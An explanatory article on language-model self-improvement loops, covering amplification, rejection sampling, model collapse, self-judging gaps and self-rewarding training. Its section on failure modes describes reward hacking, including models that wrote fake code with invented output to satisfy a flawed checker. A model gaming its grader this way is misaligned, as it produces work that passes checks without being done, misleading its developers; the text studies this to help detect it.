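# Degradation and saturation across rounds of language-model self-improvement

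## What a self-improvement loop is, and how it resembles amplification

A self-improvement loop trains a language model on its own outputs. The model produces answers, and developers use some signal to select among them, train the model on the selection, and repeat the process with the new model. Each pass is a round, which many authors call an "iteration" or "generation". In published experiments, performance tends to rise quickly and level off after a few rounds. In some loops, performance falls while the scores the model gives its own answers keep rising.

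Developers use self-improvement loops mostly because people are slow and expensive at writing and grading training examples, and because human feedback helps less where a model already does about as well as its graders. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, define self-improvement as a loop that runs without continuing human annotation and in which each round builds on the last. Such a loop can still use a separate grading model, a stronger teacher or a program that checks answers. The definition therefore covers both a model that grades its own essays and a model whose every proof goes through a proof checker, and there is no reason to expect these to behave alike.

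### The four steps

Suppose a model writes sixteen solutions to each of several thousand school mathematics problems. A signal accepts or rejects each solution, or ranks them, and the developers use the results to train the model. If they train it to imitate only the accepted solutions, the method is rejection sampling. If they pair a preferred solution with a rejected one, they often use direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred text more probable relative to the rejected text, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before training. The updated model then starts the next round by writing sixteen new solutions to each problem. A round is therefore much larger than a training step, which is a single update of the model's weights.

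Loops differ mostly in how they select outputs. Some use an exact check, such as a known answer, a proof checker or a test suite for a program. Others use a judge, a language model that grades outputs and can be wrong. Others use agreement, treating the most common answer among the samples as correct. The model can also criticise and revise its own draft, then train on the revision, and developers can give it written principles to criticise or grade by. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups most of these methods under one mechanism, generating outputs and then filtering them, and identifies the quality of the filter as the bottleneck.

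In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) survey 1,250 papers and rank the signals. Proof checkers come first, followed by running code against tests, then learned judges, and finally a model's own confidence or self-agreement. Tests rank below proofs because a wrong program can pass them. Reported gains roughly follow this order, though they present this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law.

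### Iterated amplification

The idea of training a model on the output of a better-resourced version of itself is older than most of these experiments. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) wanted a training signal for tasks that no person can demonstrate or grade unaided, such as designing a city's transit system. Their proposal, iterated amplification, starts with a human expert H and a model X. Given a question, H writes a subquestion and X answers it. They repeat this a fixed number of times, and then H composes a final answer. The paper calls this arrangement Amplify^H(X). X is then trained to predict the arrangement's answer in a single step.

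At the start X answers at random, so H with X's help does no better than H alone, and X learns to answer the simple questions H can handle without help. Once X can answer those, H can break slightly harder questions into them. X then learns to answer the harder ones, which lets H take on harder questions still. Even if the teamwork is so inefficient that ten copies of X under H's direction do only 10% better than one copy, X can still learn from them. If all goes well, X ends up approximating an enormous team of copies of H.

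Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems, with a hard-coded algorithm standing in for the human. In one problem, X had to say where an element lands after up to 64 applications of a shuffle, and the decomposition split the task into two steps that each applied the shuffle half as many times. X learned the tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the true answers, and it used 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the decomposition algorithm, where ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled examples. These results are encouraging about the stability of the process, but the experiments did not test whether people can decompose real problems, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge. Seven years later, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) still listed the method among those that nobody had evaluated on realistic tasks.

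The two halves of the process are called amplification and distillation. Amplification means using a model with extra computation to get better answers than it gives alone, and distillation means training a model to give those answers directly. The best-known success is DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, which Ord (2025) describes in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. It combined a network that proposes moves with a search that consults the network thousands of times. The search played better than the network alone, so the developers trained the network to predict the search's choices, then ran the search again with the improved network. Ord infers that this continued for about 1,960 rounds before the plateau, when the network alone could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting the search's choices. By then the program had an Elo rating (a scale of playing strength) of 5,185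 with search and 3,055 without. The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol was rated 3,739.

### How far the likeness goes

At first sight, a language-model loop fits this scheme fairly well. Drawing sixteen samples and keeping the one a judge prefers uses more computation than answering once, and it should give a better answer. Drafting, criticising and revising should do the same. Both methods are forms of amplification, and training the model on the results is distillation.

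Some experiments copy the structure closely. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator*, a model solves addition problems by writing out its reasoning. The next version is trained to give the same answers without the reasoning, and then writes out its reasoning to solve further problems. *Beyond Self-Consistency* (2026) trains a model's first attempt to match what the model writes after seeing its own earlier attempts. In an idealised version with exact distillation, each refinement by the trained model is equivalent to several by the original.

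Unlike amplification, most self-improvement loops contain no human. Christiano's 2018 amplification proposal includes a human, H, because nothing else defines a good answer. The objective depends on how H chooses subquestions and weighs the replies. AlphaGo Zero didn't need H because the rules of Go determine who won. OpenAI makes the same distinction in its account of amplification, where AlphaGo Zero's method strengthens an existing training signal, while amplification has to build one. A loop with an exact checker is therefore closer to AlphaGo Zero than to amplification. A loop in which the model grades itself has neither a human nor fixed rules to define a good answer, so its objective becomes whatever the model happens to score highly.

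Most loops also leave out decomposition. They sample and grade whole answers, so the judge's problem is as hard as the solver's, and choosing among sixteen samples cannot produce an answer that none of them contains. Subquestions are meant to avoid both problems, but they introduce others. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a study in which handing out subtasks helped with factual and reading-comprehension questions but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks captured what a conversation was about but not whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

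The loop experiments provide evidence on whether repeated selection and retraining compounds gains or errors, which is one part of amplification. They provide much less evidence about a human who coordinates the work.

### The arithmetic of one round

How much can one round gain? Let $p$ be the share of the model's answers to a question that are correct. The filter accepts correct answers at a rate TPR (true-positive rate) and wrong ones at a rate FPR (false-positive rate). Among accepted answers the correct share is

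$$p' = \frac{p\cdot \mathrm{TPR}}{p\cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-p)\cdot \mathrm{FPR}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{\mathrm{TPR}}{\mathrm{FPR}}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by TPR/FPR. For example, a hypothetical judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has a ratio of 3. A model that starts at 50% accuracy has odds of 1 to 1, and three rounds raise them to 3, 9 and then 27 to 1, or 75%, 90% and 96% accuracy. Even a rather poor judge like this one brings the model close to perfect accuracy, which partly explains the appeal of these loops.

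If the judge accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, the ratio is 1 and filtering changes nothing. If it accepts wrong answers more often, each round makes the model worse.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same arithmetic for a single round of filtering without training. Its "verifier gain" is the correct share among accepted answers minus the solver's accuracy, or 25 points in the first round above. This is closely related to the generation-verification gap, which measures how much a model's own verdicts improve its answers. Across 37 models and nine benchmarks, models gained least when they checked their own solutions, and better solvers were more prone to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models of the same family. Self-improvement loops usually rely on this kind of judge, so the example above is probably too optimistic.

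The example assumes that distillation is perfect, so that the new model is right exactly as often as its training data, and that the rates stay fixed from round to round.

Distillation is far from perfect. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, trained a model on its own programs, keeping only those that passed every test. According to the formula, a false-positive rate of zero should bring accuracy to 100% in one round wherever the model can find any correct answer. Accuracy on new problems rose only from 20.4% to 25.5%. When they diluted the training set with failing programs in a further experiment, the gain shrank in proportion, from 7.4 percentage points with an all-correct set to 3.6 with a half-correct one. Discarding three quarters of the correct programs barely reduced the gain, as long as enough remained to fill the set. A strict filter that lets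 through few wrong answers may therefore be worth using even if it also rejects many correct ones.

The assumption of fixed rates has a theory behind it. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied reinforcement learning, in which the model samples several answers at every training step and shifts probability toward those that score above the group's average. For the share $b$ of bad answers to a question they derive

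$$\dot b = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(b)}\,b^2(1-b)^2, \qquad J = \mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ the spread of the rewards. Only $J$ can change sign. If it is positive, bad answers die out, and a noisy grader merely slows things down; at zero nothing moves; below zero bad answers take over. Experiments on Python tasks with artificial noise showed the switch at zero. The equation also stands still at $b=1$: a question the model never answers correctly stays unsolved, because there is no correct sample to reward. On this account training mostly moves probability among answers the model could already give, an effect known as sharpening.

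Rad and colleagues note that the rates may drift as training goes on, in which case $J$ gives only the direction at each moment. One reason to expect drift is that a loop removes only the errors its verifier can detect, as *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) points out. After a round or two, the wrong answers that remain are disproportionately the ones that get past the verifier.

The invented judge's mistakes could also be systematic instead of random. In this version, it has the same starting rates of 0.9 and 0.3, but it always rejects most wrong answers and has a blind spot for the rest. The middle column below assumes that a third of wrong answers fall in the blind spot and that the judge accepts them as often as correct ones. The next column assumes that 30% fall there and that the judge accepts all of them. Both columns still assume perfect distillation.

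| Round | Correct, random mistakes | Correct, blind spot accepted at 0.9 | Correct, blind spot always accepted | Judge's acceptance rate in the previous column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 92.5% |
| 2 | 90% | 75% | 73% | 92.7% |
| 3 | 96% | 75% | 71% | 92.9% |
| 4 | 99% | 75% | 69% | 93.1% |

The three judges look identical before training, and the three loops look identical after one round. After that, one loop keeps improving, one abruptly stops improving, and one gets worse while its judge's scores slowly rise.

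Real training runs show the same split. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced faults into an arithmetic checker. Moderate random errors only delayed learning. When the checker accepted answers that were merely close, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about training step 50 and progress stalled. When it accepted anything containing the word "python", the models began writing fake code with made-up output, and accuracy fell to near zero. A very low false-positive rate at the start did not prevent these failures. The false-positive rate can also rise when a language model judges itself. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a self-judge's rate rose from 0.65 to 0.91 while $J$ fell from 0.31 to 0.06.

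Drift isn't inevitable, at least over short runs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes training three model families with ordinary, imperfect test suites. The share of wrongly rewarded programs shrank in one family, as the theory predicts, and stayed flat in the other two.

### What to measure, and what can go wrong

The usual score is pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. If a model solves every question with probability 0.3, its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@16 is 99.7%. A model that always solves half the questions and never solves the rest scores 50% on both. The second model has the higher pass@1, but on half the questions it produces no correct answers to select.

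Two further quantities describe the model's output distribution. Entropy, $-\sum p\log p$ over the possible outputs, is high when the model spreads its probability widely and zero when it always gives the same output. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum p\log(p/q)$, measures how far a distribution $p$ has moved from a reference $q$, typically the model before training. Developers often penalise this divergence to keep the model close to the reference.

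A self-improvement loop plateaus when further rounds bring no gain, and collapses when performance falls well below its peak. In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026), a model that initially scored 45.5% on a mathematics benchmark was trained on its own unfiltered solutions to easier problems. Its score peaked at 46.8% after one round and was down to 41.4% after five. With a filter that checked the reasoning as well as the answer, the same model reached 51.2% and was still improving.

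Reward hacking means that the measured reward rises without the achievement it was meant to measure, as in the last two columns of the table. Loss of diversity appears as falling entropy or pass@k, often while pass@1 remains good. *Mind the Gap* (2024) found no such loss when outputs were filtered against true answers, but a clear loss when a larger, fallible model filtered them. This happened because the solver had settled on a wrong answer to some questions, and the larger model accepted it.

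Value drift is an unintended change across rounds in what a model favours or refuses. It is the easiest of the five to miss. A mathematics score doesn't measure it, and KL divergence measures how much a model has changed but not whether the change matters, so value drift needs a separate test.

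## Keeping only the correct answers: rejection sampling in mathematics and code

In the simplest self-improvement loop, a model writes text, the next model trains on all of it without filtering, and the process repeats. This is a useful baseline for rejection sampling because a filter has to both pick out good answers and make up for any damage caused by training a model on its own output.

### Training on everything the model writes

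Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this damage model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses the tails of the original distribution, such as rare words, facts and phrasings. In late collapse, it converges on a distribution that has little variance and barely resembles the original. They trace the process to three errors that compound over generations: finite samples miss rare events, a model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may not find the best fit.

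The sampling error is the easiest to work out. If an event has probability $q$ and a model generates $M$ samples, the chance that none of them contains the event is $(1-q)^M$, or about 37% when $q = 1/M$. If the next model fits those samples perfectly, it gives the event a probability of zero, and no later generation can recover it. After enough generations only one event remains, but common events last much longer than rare ones. The chance that two random draws differ is multiplied on average by $1-1/M$ each generation, so with a million samples it barely changes in ten generations. Sampling error alone should therefore remove rare events quickly but take a very long time to produce late-stage collapse.

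Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it continue each 64-token block of that text, and trained the next generation on the continuations. Later generations predicted real text clearly worse when none of the original text was kept, though they still learned some of the task. Performance dropped only slightly when a random 10% of the original text was mixed in each time. The generated text drifted toward sequences to which the first model assigned high probability, but it also included some that the first model would almost never have produced. They generated text with beam search, which searches for high-probability continuations, so the procedure removed some variety before the next generation was trained.

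Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that the result depends on discarding the old data. They trained sequences of language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model generated a new dataset as large as the original, which either replaced the earlier data or was added to it before the next model was trained from scratch. Test loss rose over the generations when the data was replaced, but stayed level or fell when it accumulated. Dataset size explains only part of the difference, because the models still got worse, though more slowly, when they were trained on only new synthetic data in the same quantity as the accumulated data.

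A toy case explains why. Suppose each generation estimates a single number by averaging a batch of noisy data points, then generates a new batch around its estimate. Let $v$ be the error variance that one batch contributes. With replacement, every generation adds another $v$. With accumulation, the newest batch makes up only $1/i$ of the data in generation $i$, so it moves the estimate $1/i$ as far and adds only $v/i^2$. After $n$ generations the totals are

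$$\text{replace: } nv, \qquad \text{replace with a growing set: } v\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i}\approx v\ln n, \qquad \text{accumulate: } v\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,v .$$

The first two totals grow forever, and the third never exceeds about $1.64v$. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove a corresponding bound for linear regression.

Bounding the error does not make a later model better than the first. Accumulation also worked less well for images, where models of human faces kept slowly getting worse and stopped generating details such as glasses. Both sides agree that replacement does harm, and they mostly disagree about which assumption fits practice. According to *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), later analyses argue that the severity of collapse depends on strong assumptions and may be lower in realistic training.

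Accumulation is the more natural assumption for web text, but self-improvement loops are often closer to replacement, because developers sample a fresh training set from the newest model each round. Many loops still restart training from the original model every time, so its weights carry over some influence of the original data.

Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, ran the unfiltered loop on much more capable models, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, whose pre-training data is public. In each round the model received prompts of 0, 3 or 64 tokens from that data and continued them until it had written a billion tokens, then trained on that text. They ran three rounds for each prompt length, and the average score on six benchmarks fell gradually, dropping in every round of every run. The 7B model started at 59.9 and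 ended between 58.4 and 59.0. The 13B model started at 65.3 and ended between 63.1 and 63.6.

Extra training alone does not seem to cause the decline. After training on a billion tokens of real text from OLMo-2's second training stage, the 7B model rose to 60.6 and the 13B model stayed at 65.3. Filtering by perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text, didn't help. Keeping the middle third worked best, but it left the 7B model's score unchanged after one round. Nakamura and colleagues had suspected a loss of diversity, but found no consistent relationship between the diversity of the generated text and benchmark scores. They conclude that the gains in successful self-improvement come from outside intelligence that people build into the pipeline. Perplexity was the only filter they tried, so this conclusion rests partly on a comparison with other people's experiments, but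 it fits the results when developers check outputs against an answer key.

### STaR and ReST-EM

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) built one of the first such loops for reasoning in language models. They started with the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, a few worked examples, and a large set of questions with known answers but no worked solutions. In each round, the model wrote out its reasoning and an answer to every question. They kept the reasoning that led to a correct answer, fine-tuned the original GPT-J on it, and used the resulting model to attempt the questions again. They repeated this until performance stopped improving.

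Progress was quick at first. On addition problems, one round of the version with hints (described below) raised accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32%. After 16 rounds, accuracy across sums of up to five digits reached 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without any written reasoning.

As in the theory from the previous section, the model learns nothing from questions it never answers correctly, so the loop eventually stalls. Zelikman and colleagues tried to get around this by giving the model the correct answer as a hint and asking for reasoning that led to it. They then trained on that reasoning as though the model had produced it without the hint.

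| Accuracy (%) | GPT-J with worked examples | GPT-J fine-tuned to answer directly | STaR without hints | STaR with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge, five options) | 36.6 | 60.0 | 68.8 | 72.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.1 | 5.8 | 10.1 | 10.7 |

On CommonsenseQA, hints raised the share of training questions in use from 70% to 87%, and the final score nearly matched that of a fine-tuned GPT-3 thirty times larger. On GSM8K, hints made almost no difference. After 36 rounds, the model was training on only a quarter of the questions. Ten more rounds with hints brought that to 29%, with hinted solutions making up just 0.5%. Presumably the model was too weak to justify most answers even when given them.

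An answer key also checks only the answer, so unsound reasoning can pass the filter. If a model reasons soundly on 10% of the questions in a five-option test and guesses at random on the rest, it gets another 18% right by luck, and only about a third of the reasoning that passes is sound. Zelikman and colleagues saw this problem when they tried replacing hints with sampling at a higher temperature, a setting that makes outputs more random. More answers were right for the wrong reasons, and on arithmetic the written working became meaningless and learning stalled. The 2026 experiment in the previous section also suggests that checking the reasoning helps, since a filter on both reasoning and answers kept a model improving through five rounds.

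In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) scaled up the approach with Google's PaLM 2 language models and called it ReST-EM. They trained on 7,500 competition mathematics problems from MATH and 2,342 introductory programming tasks from APPS. ReST-EM samples many solutions per problem at a temperature above zero, whereas STaR took one attempt. It keeps the solutions with a correct answer or a program that passes, fine-tunes the original model on them until a validation score stops improving, and then samples again from the new model. It doesn't use hints, because in early trials they produced many solutions with the right answer but bad reasoning.

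The name comes from expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method that alternates between two steps. If $p_t(y\mid x)$ is the model's probability of writing solution $y$ to problem $x$, and $r(x,y)$ is 1 for correct solutions and 0 otherwise, the steps are

$$q_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\; r(x,y)\,p_t(y\mid x), \qquad p_{t+1} = \arg\min_{p}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(q_{t+1}\,\|\,p\big).$$

Each round filters the model's sampled solutions for correct answers, then trains a model to imitate those that passed. With exact optimisation, no round can reduce a lower bound on the log-probability of a correct answer, but this guarantee covers only the training problems. Singh and colleagues found that gains shrank after a couple of rounds, and they suspected overfitting to a small set of problems. Several rounds still worked better than one, and training on the model's own solutions improved it more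 than training on human-written ones. Pass@k also rose, so the model did not lose coverage as its accuracy improved.

Each round of training restarts from the original model because continuing from the previous round's model gave about the same score on the target task but much worse transfer to other tasks.

### Higher scores, less variety

In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) measured what else changes while accuracy rises, and called the pattern they found self-improvement reversal. They trained three open models, LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B, on CommonsenseQA, GSM8K, MATH and MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. Round 1 was ordinary fine-tuning on the solutions that came with each dataset. In rounds 2 to 5, they had the current model write 50 answers to each training problem, then used the known answers to sort these into correct and incorrect.

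The experiments compared three ways of training on the sorted answers: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the correct answers, as in STaR; DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect answers; and alternating between SFT and DPO. In all three, each round continued from the previous round's model instead of restarting.

| Pass@1 (%), round 1 → best later round | LLaMA-2-7B | Mistral-7B | LLaMA3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
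| CommonsenseQA | 65.4 → 74.1 (alternating) | 73.4 → 79.9 (DPO) | 75.4 → 80.5 (alternating) |
| GSM8K | 41.6 → 53.9 (SFT) | 61.8 → 72.8 (alternating) | 66.4 → 73.3 (alternating) |
| MBPP | 19.0 → 23.6 (DPO) | 35.2 → 37.0 (DPO) | 44.2 → 46.4 (DPO) |

Gains on MATH were modest, with SFT raising LLaMA-2 from 5.9% to 8.1% and LLaMA3 from 15.3% to 18.7%. Across the benchmarks, scores levelled off or fell slightly after four or five rounds. The table shows the method and round with the best test score for each model, so it somewhat overstates the loop's benefit. DPO and the alternating method did best where more than half of the round-1 model's sampled answers were correct, and SFT did best where fewer were.

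Wu and colleagues then took the test problems that a later Mistral-7B model solved and the round-1 model had failed, and gave the round-1 model up to 64 attempts at each. It solved nearly all of them. This suggests that the loop mostly taught the model to give on its first attempt answers it could already produce sometimes, which is sharpening. The CommonsenseQA results are very weak evidence for this, because 64 random guesses among five options would almost certainly include the right one. The GSM8K results are stronger evidence, because the answers are numbers and a lucky guess is much less likely.

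They measured diversity in three ways, each time on 50 answers per problem:

- Distinct n-grams counts the different word sequences of length one to five in a set of answers, and so measures variety of wording.
- Sentence-BERT, a model that turns text into vectors, gives a measure of meaning: one minus the average cosine similarity between answers.
- Distinct equations, for mathematics only, is the share of all the equations in the answers that are unique.

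All three measures fell over the rounds under all three training methods, although DPO kept slightly more variety of meaning than SFT. Some of the fall could be an artefact of sample size. As accuracy rises, there are more correct answers per problem, and a larger set of answers contains more repeats, so the share of unique equations among correct answers would tend to fall even if the model were no more likely to repeat itself. The same effect should have raised the share among incorrect answers, which were becoming fewer, but Wu and colleagues found that it fell there too.

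They tested generalisation by giving the models trained on GSM8K algebra problems from MATH, which come in five levels of difficulty. Overall accuracy dropped under SFT and the alternating method but rose under DPO. They also computed a "group disparity", the gap between accuracy on the easiest and hardest levels divided by accuracy on the easiest, and this widened under all three methods. They read the DPO result as a gain on simple problems at the expense of complex ones, but the disparity measure alone can't establish that. If accuracy rose from 40% to 50% on the easiest level and stayed at 10% on the hardest, the disparity would still widen from 0.75 to 0.8.

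The losses under SFT are harder to dismiss, but they may come partly from continuing to train the previous round's model, which Singh and colleagues found hurts transfer.

### Why the training set narrows

Rejection sampling skews the training set toward easy problems. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 2% of the time, 50 attempts at each give about 45 correct solutions to the first and one to the second. The easy problem then appears about 45 times as often in the next round's training data, and problems the model never solves do not appear at all. Researchers call the resulting loss of hard problems and unusual solutions tail narrowing.

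Common solutions can crowd out rare ones within a single problem, but the reason is less obvious, because an exact filter accepts any correct solution. If 80% of a model's correct solutions use one method and 20% another, the accepted solutions split in about the same proportion. Small samples can miss a rare method, as in model collapse, but the sampling temperature probably matters more. Wu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.75, which raises each probability to the power $1/0.75$ and rescales. If this applied to whole solutions, odds of 4 to 1 between the two methods would become about 6 to 1 in the training set. If each new model reproduced the odds in its training set exactly, sampling would sharpen them again every round, and they would reach about 80 to 1 after four rounds without the filter rejecting any correct solution. Real sampling applies the temperature token by token,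 so these numbers are only illustrative, but the direction should be the same. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models in their unfiltered loop got worse faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0 when new data replaced the old, which is consistent with this effect.

Raising the temperature does not fully solve the problem, as STaR's arithmetic results show. *B-STaR* (2024) treats the choice of temperature as a balance between exploration (finding varied correct answers) and exploitation (using the reward to pick out good ones). The best settings change during training, so before each round the method tries different temperatures and acceptance thresholds on a small sample of questions (600 for MATH) and picks the combination with the highest "balance score". In preliminary trials, drawing more samples per question generally helped, so the method draws as many as the computing budget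 allows.

### The generation-verification gap

STaR, ReST-EM and Wu's loops all depend on known answers. Without them, a model has to filter its own work, and how far that can take it depends on the generation-verification gap. *Mind the Gap* defines this quantity formally. Let $u(x,y)$ be the true value of answer $y$ to question $x$, for example 1 if correct and 0 if not, and let $J(f)$ be the average value of the answers that model $f$ gives. A judge $g$ assigns each answer a score $\hat u_g(x,y)$, and a function $w$ turns scores into weights. In rejection sampling $w$ is 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. Reweighting the model's answers gives a new distribution, and the gap is how much better that distribution is:

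$$f[w(\hat u_g)](y\mid x)\;\propto\; f(y\mid x)\,w(\hat u_g(x,y)), \qquad \mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f).$$

In a self-improvement loop, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. Suppose it gives five answers to a question, three of them correct. It accepts three of the five, and two of those are correct. Accuracy rises from 60% to 66.7%, so the gap is 6.7 percentage points. The relative gap divides this by the 40 points of possible improvement, which gives about 17%.

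If training reproduces the filtered answers to within an error $\varepsilon$, the next model improves by at least $\mathrm{gap}-\varepsilon$. Measuring the gap directly is therefore more informative than comparing scores before and after training, which can rise for other reasons. In *Mind the Gap*, for example, two models improved after one round on GSM8K by more than their gaps could explain, because fine-tuning had also taught them the answer format the benchmark expects.

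The paper measured the gap in base models from several families, with 128 answers per question. These are the results on GSM8K for Qwen-1.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. For these results, each model wrote an assessment of every answer, scored the answer from 1 to 10, and kept those that scored at least 8. The relative gap is an average over questions, so it doesn't follow directly from the other columns.

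| Parameters | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Relative gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 11.3 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| 1.8B | 32.8 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 4B | 50.2 | 2.1 | 6.9 |
| 7B | 53.2 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| 14B | 63.9 | 1.7 | 8.0 |
| 32B | 70.3 | 1.8 | 8.4 |
| 72B | 74.6 | 2.5 | 15.0 |

The relative gap grew with model size, apart from a dip at 7B, and the paper conjectures that it rises linearly with the logarithm of pre-training compute. The absolute gap showed no such trend. Larger models judged better, but they also made fewer and subtler mistakes. The trend in the relative gap was absent from some instruction-tuned models, and it also depended on the method of judging. When the 14B model chose between the words "correct" and "incorrect" without writing out its reasoning, filtering made its answers worse at the thresholds that suited most other models.

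A stronger outside judge helped much more. In the Qwen-2 family, the smallest model gained 3.4 points when it judged its own answers correct or incorrect, and 24.9 points when the 72B model judged them. Using the smallest model as the judge lowered the 72B model's accuracy by 4.1 points.

The gap also depends on the task. On trivia questions it was close to zero at every model size, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. On 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles, where checking ought to be much easier than solving, only a few of the largest models gained noticeably. Qwen-2 72B, which solved 9% of the puzzles, had a gap of 17 points.

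None of these gaps lasted long. When Qwen-1.5 models from 7B to 72B trained on answers they had approved themselves, the gap on GSM8K fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and it did not last noticeably longer in larger models. On MATH, the gap took four rounds to shrink that far. When the 7B model judged answers only as correct or incorrect, its gap nearly disappeared after one round. These verdicts drastically raised or lowered accuracy on individual questions, while written assessments mostly brought small improvements, which may be why the gap lasted longer with written assessments.

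### When the loss of variety does harm

The results on diversity seem to conflict. Wu and colleagues saw variety fall when they filtered against true answers, but Singh and colleagues saw pass@k rise with the same kind of filter. As noted earlier, *Mind the Gap* also found no loss of pass@k with such a filter, even at 128 attempts.

The likely explanation is that they measured different things. Wu's three measures describe the text of the answers, while pass@k measures how many problems the model can solve at all. If a model used to solve a problem in five ways and now always uses the same correct one, its answers vary less in wording, meaning and equations, but its pass@k has not fallen. That loss of variety doesn't matter if all anyone needs is a correct answer to that problem. Much of the variety in a weak model's answers consists of different mistakes, which rejection sampling is meant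 to remove. Nakamura and colleagues' results also suggest that text diversity is a poor guide to performance, though they studied a rather different kind of loop.

Lower diversity does harm when correct answers are lost. In *Mind the Gap* this happened both with the larger judge from the previous section and when the model filtered its own answers. Over the rounds, pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k, probably because the model rejected rare correct answers. Unusual methods may also matter on problems unlike the training set, even if they add nothing on familiar ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that lost diversity caused the poor transfer to algebra, but both happened over the same rounds, and they didn't vary one independently of the other.

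Pass@k with a large k is therefore the more useful warning sign for a developer who plans further rounds, but it counts lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions and never checks the reasoning. Some kinds of collapse can also occur with a perfectly reliable reward, as they did in some of the loops with exact checkers.

Filtering against known correct answers is the most effective remedy for the loss of variety, since it removed the drop in pass@k entirely, but developers mostly turn to self-grading because they lack such answers. Combining several of a model's own checks is an easier substitute. In *Mind the Gap*, keeping only answers that passed every check widened the generation-verification gap for almost all models, although the paper tested only one round of filtering, not a full loop.

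Models need either hints or more attempts to solve hard problems. Hints added 3.7 points to STaR on CommonsenseQA and 0.6 on GSM8K, but they risk the bad reasoning that Singh and colleagues noticed. More attempts are safer where answers are hard to guess. With a 2% success rate, 50 attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one correct solution, and 200 attempts have a 98% chance. More attempts don't correct the imbalance between easy and hard problems, because the easy ones gain solutions at the same rate. Capping the number of solutions per problem would help, and it might sacrifice little of the improvement, since discarding three quarters of the correct programs barely reduced the gain in the programming experiment from the previous section.

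If ReST-EM's later rounds faltered because it had too few problems, adding more should also help. People write problems slowly, so some developers have the model write its own. A model whose outputs are becoming less varied can then start to repeat its questions as well as its answers.

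## Self-Rewarding Language Models: training on one's own grades

Most chatbot requests, such as a request for a wedding speech, have no single correct answer, so a loop that trains on them needs a judge. The judge is usually a reward model, a separate network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and developers normally freeze it before using it. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the model grade its own answers instead. Grading also involves following instructions, so they hoped that a model that got better at following instructions would also become a better judge, and so improve beyond the limits of its human preference data.

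### How the loop runs

"Self-Rewarding Language Models" started with Llama 2 70B, a base model from Meta, and two small datasets from Open Assistant, a collection of human-written conversations with human rankings. One dataset contained 3,200 requests with highly ranked answers, and the other contained 1,630 examples of grading. Open Assistant has no written grades, so the paper used rejection sampling to create them. A model wrote justifications and scores, and only those that put the answers in the same order as the human rankings were kept. Fine-tuning on both datasets produced the first model, M1.

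Each round of self-rewarding then has four steps:

1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new requests in the style of the human examples.
2. The current model writes four answers to each request.
3. The same model grades each answer three times, and the scores are averaged. The grading prompt asks for a brief justification and a score out of five, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.
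4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a preferred and a rejected answer for DPO, unless their scores are tied.

M1's grades yielded 3,964 pairs, which trained M2, and M2's grades yielded 6,942 pairs, which trained M3. The experiment therefore had only two rounds of self-rewarding. Yuan and colleagues also tried training on good answers alone, as in rejection sampling, but this didn't help, so the method seems to depend on the contrast between the two answers in a pair.

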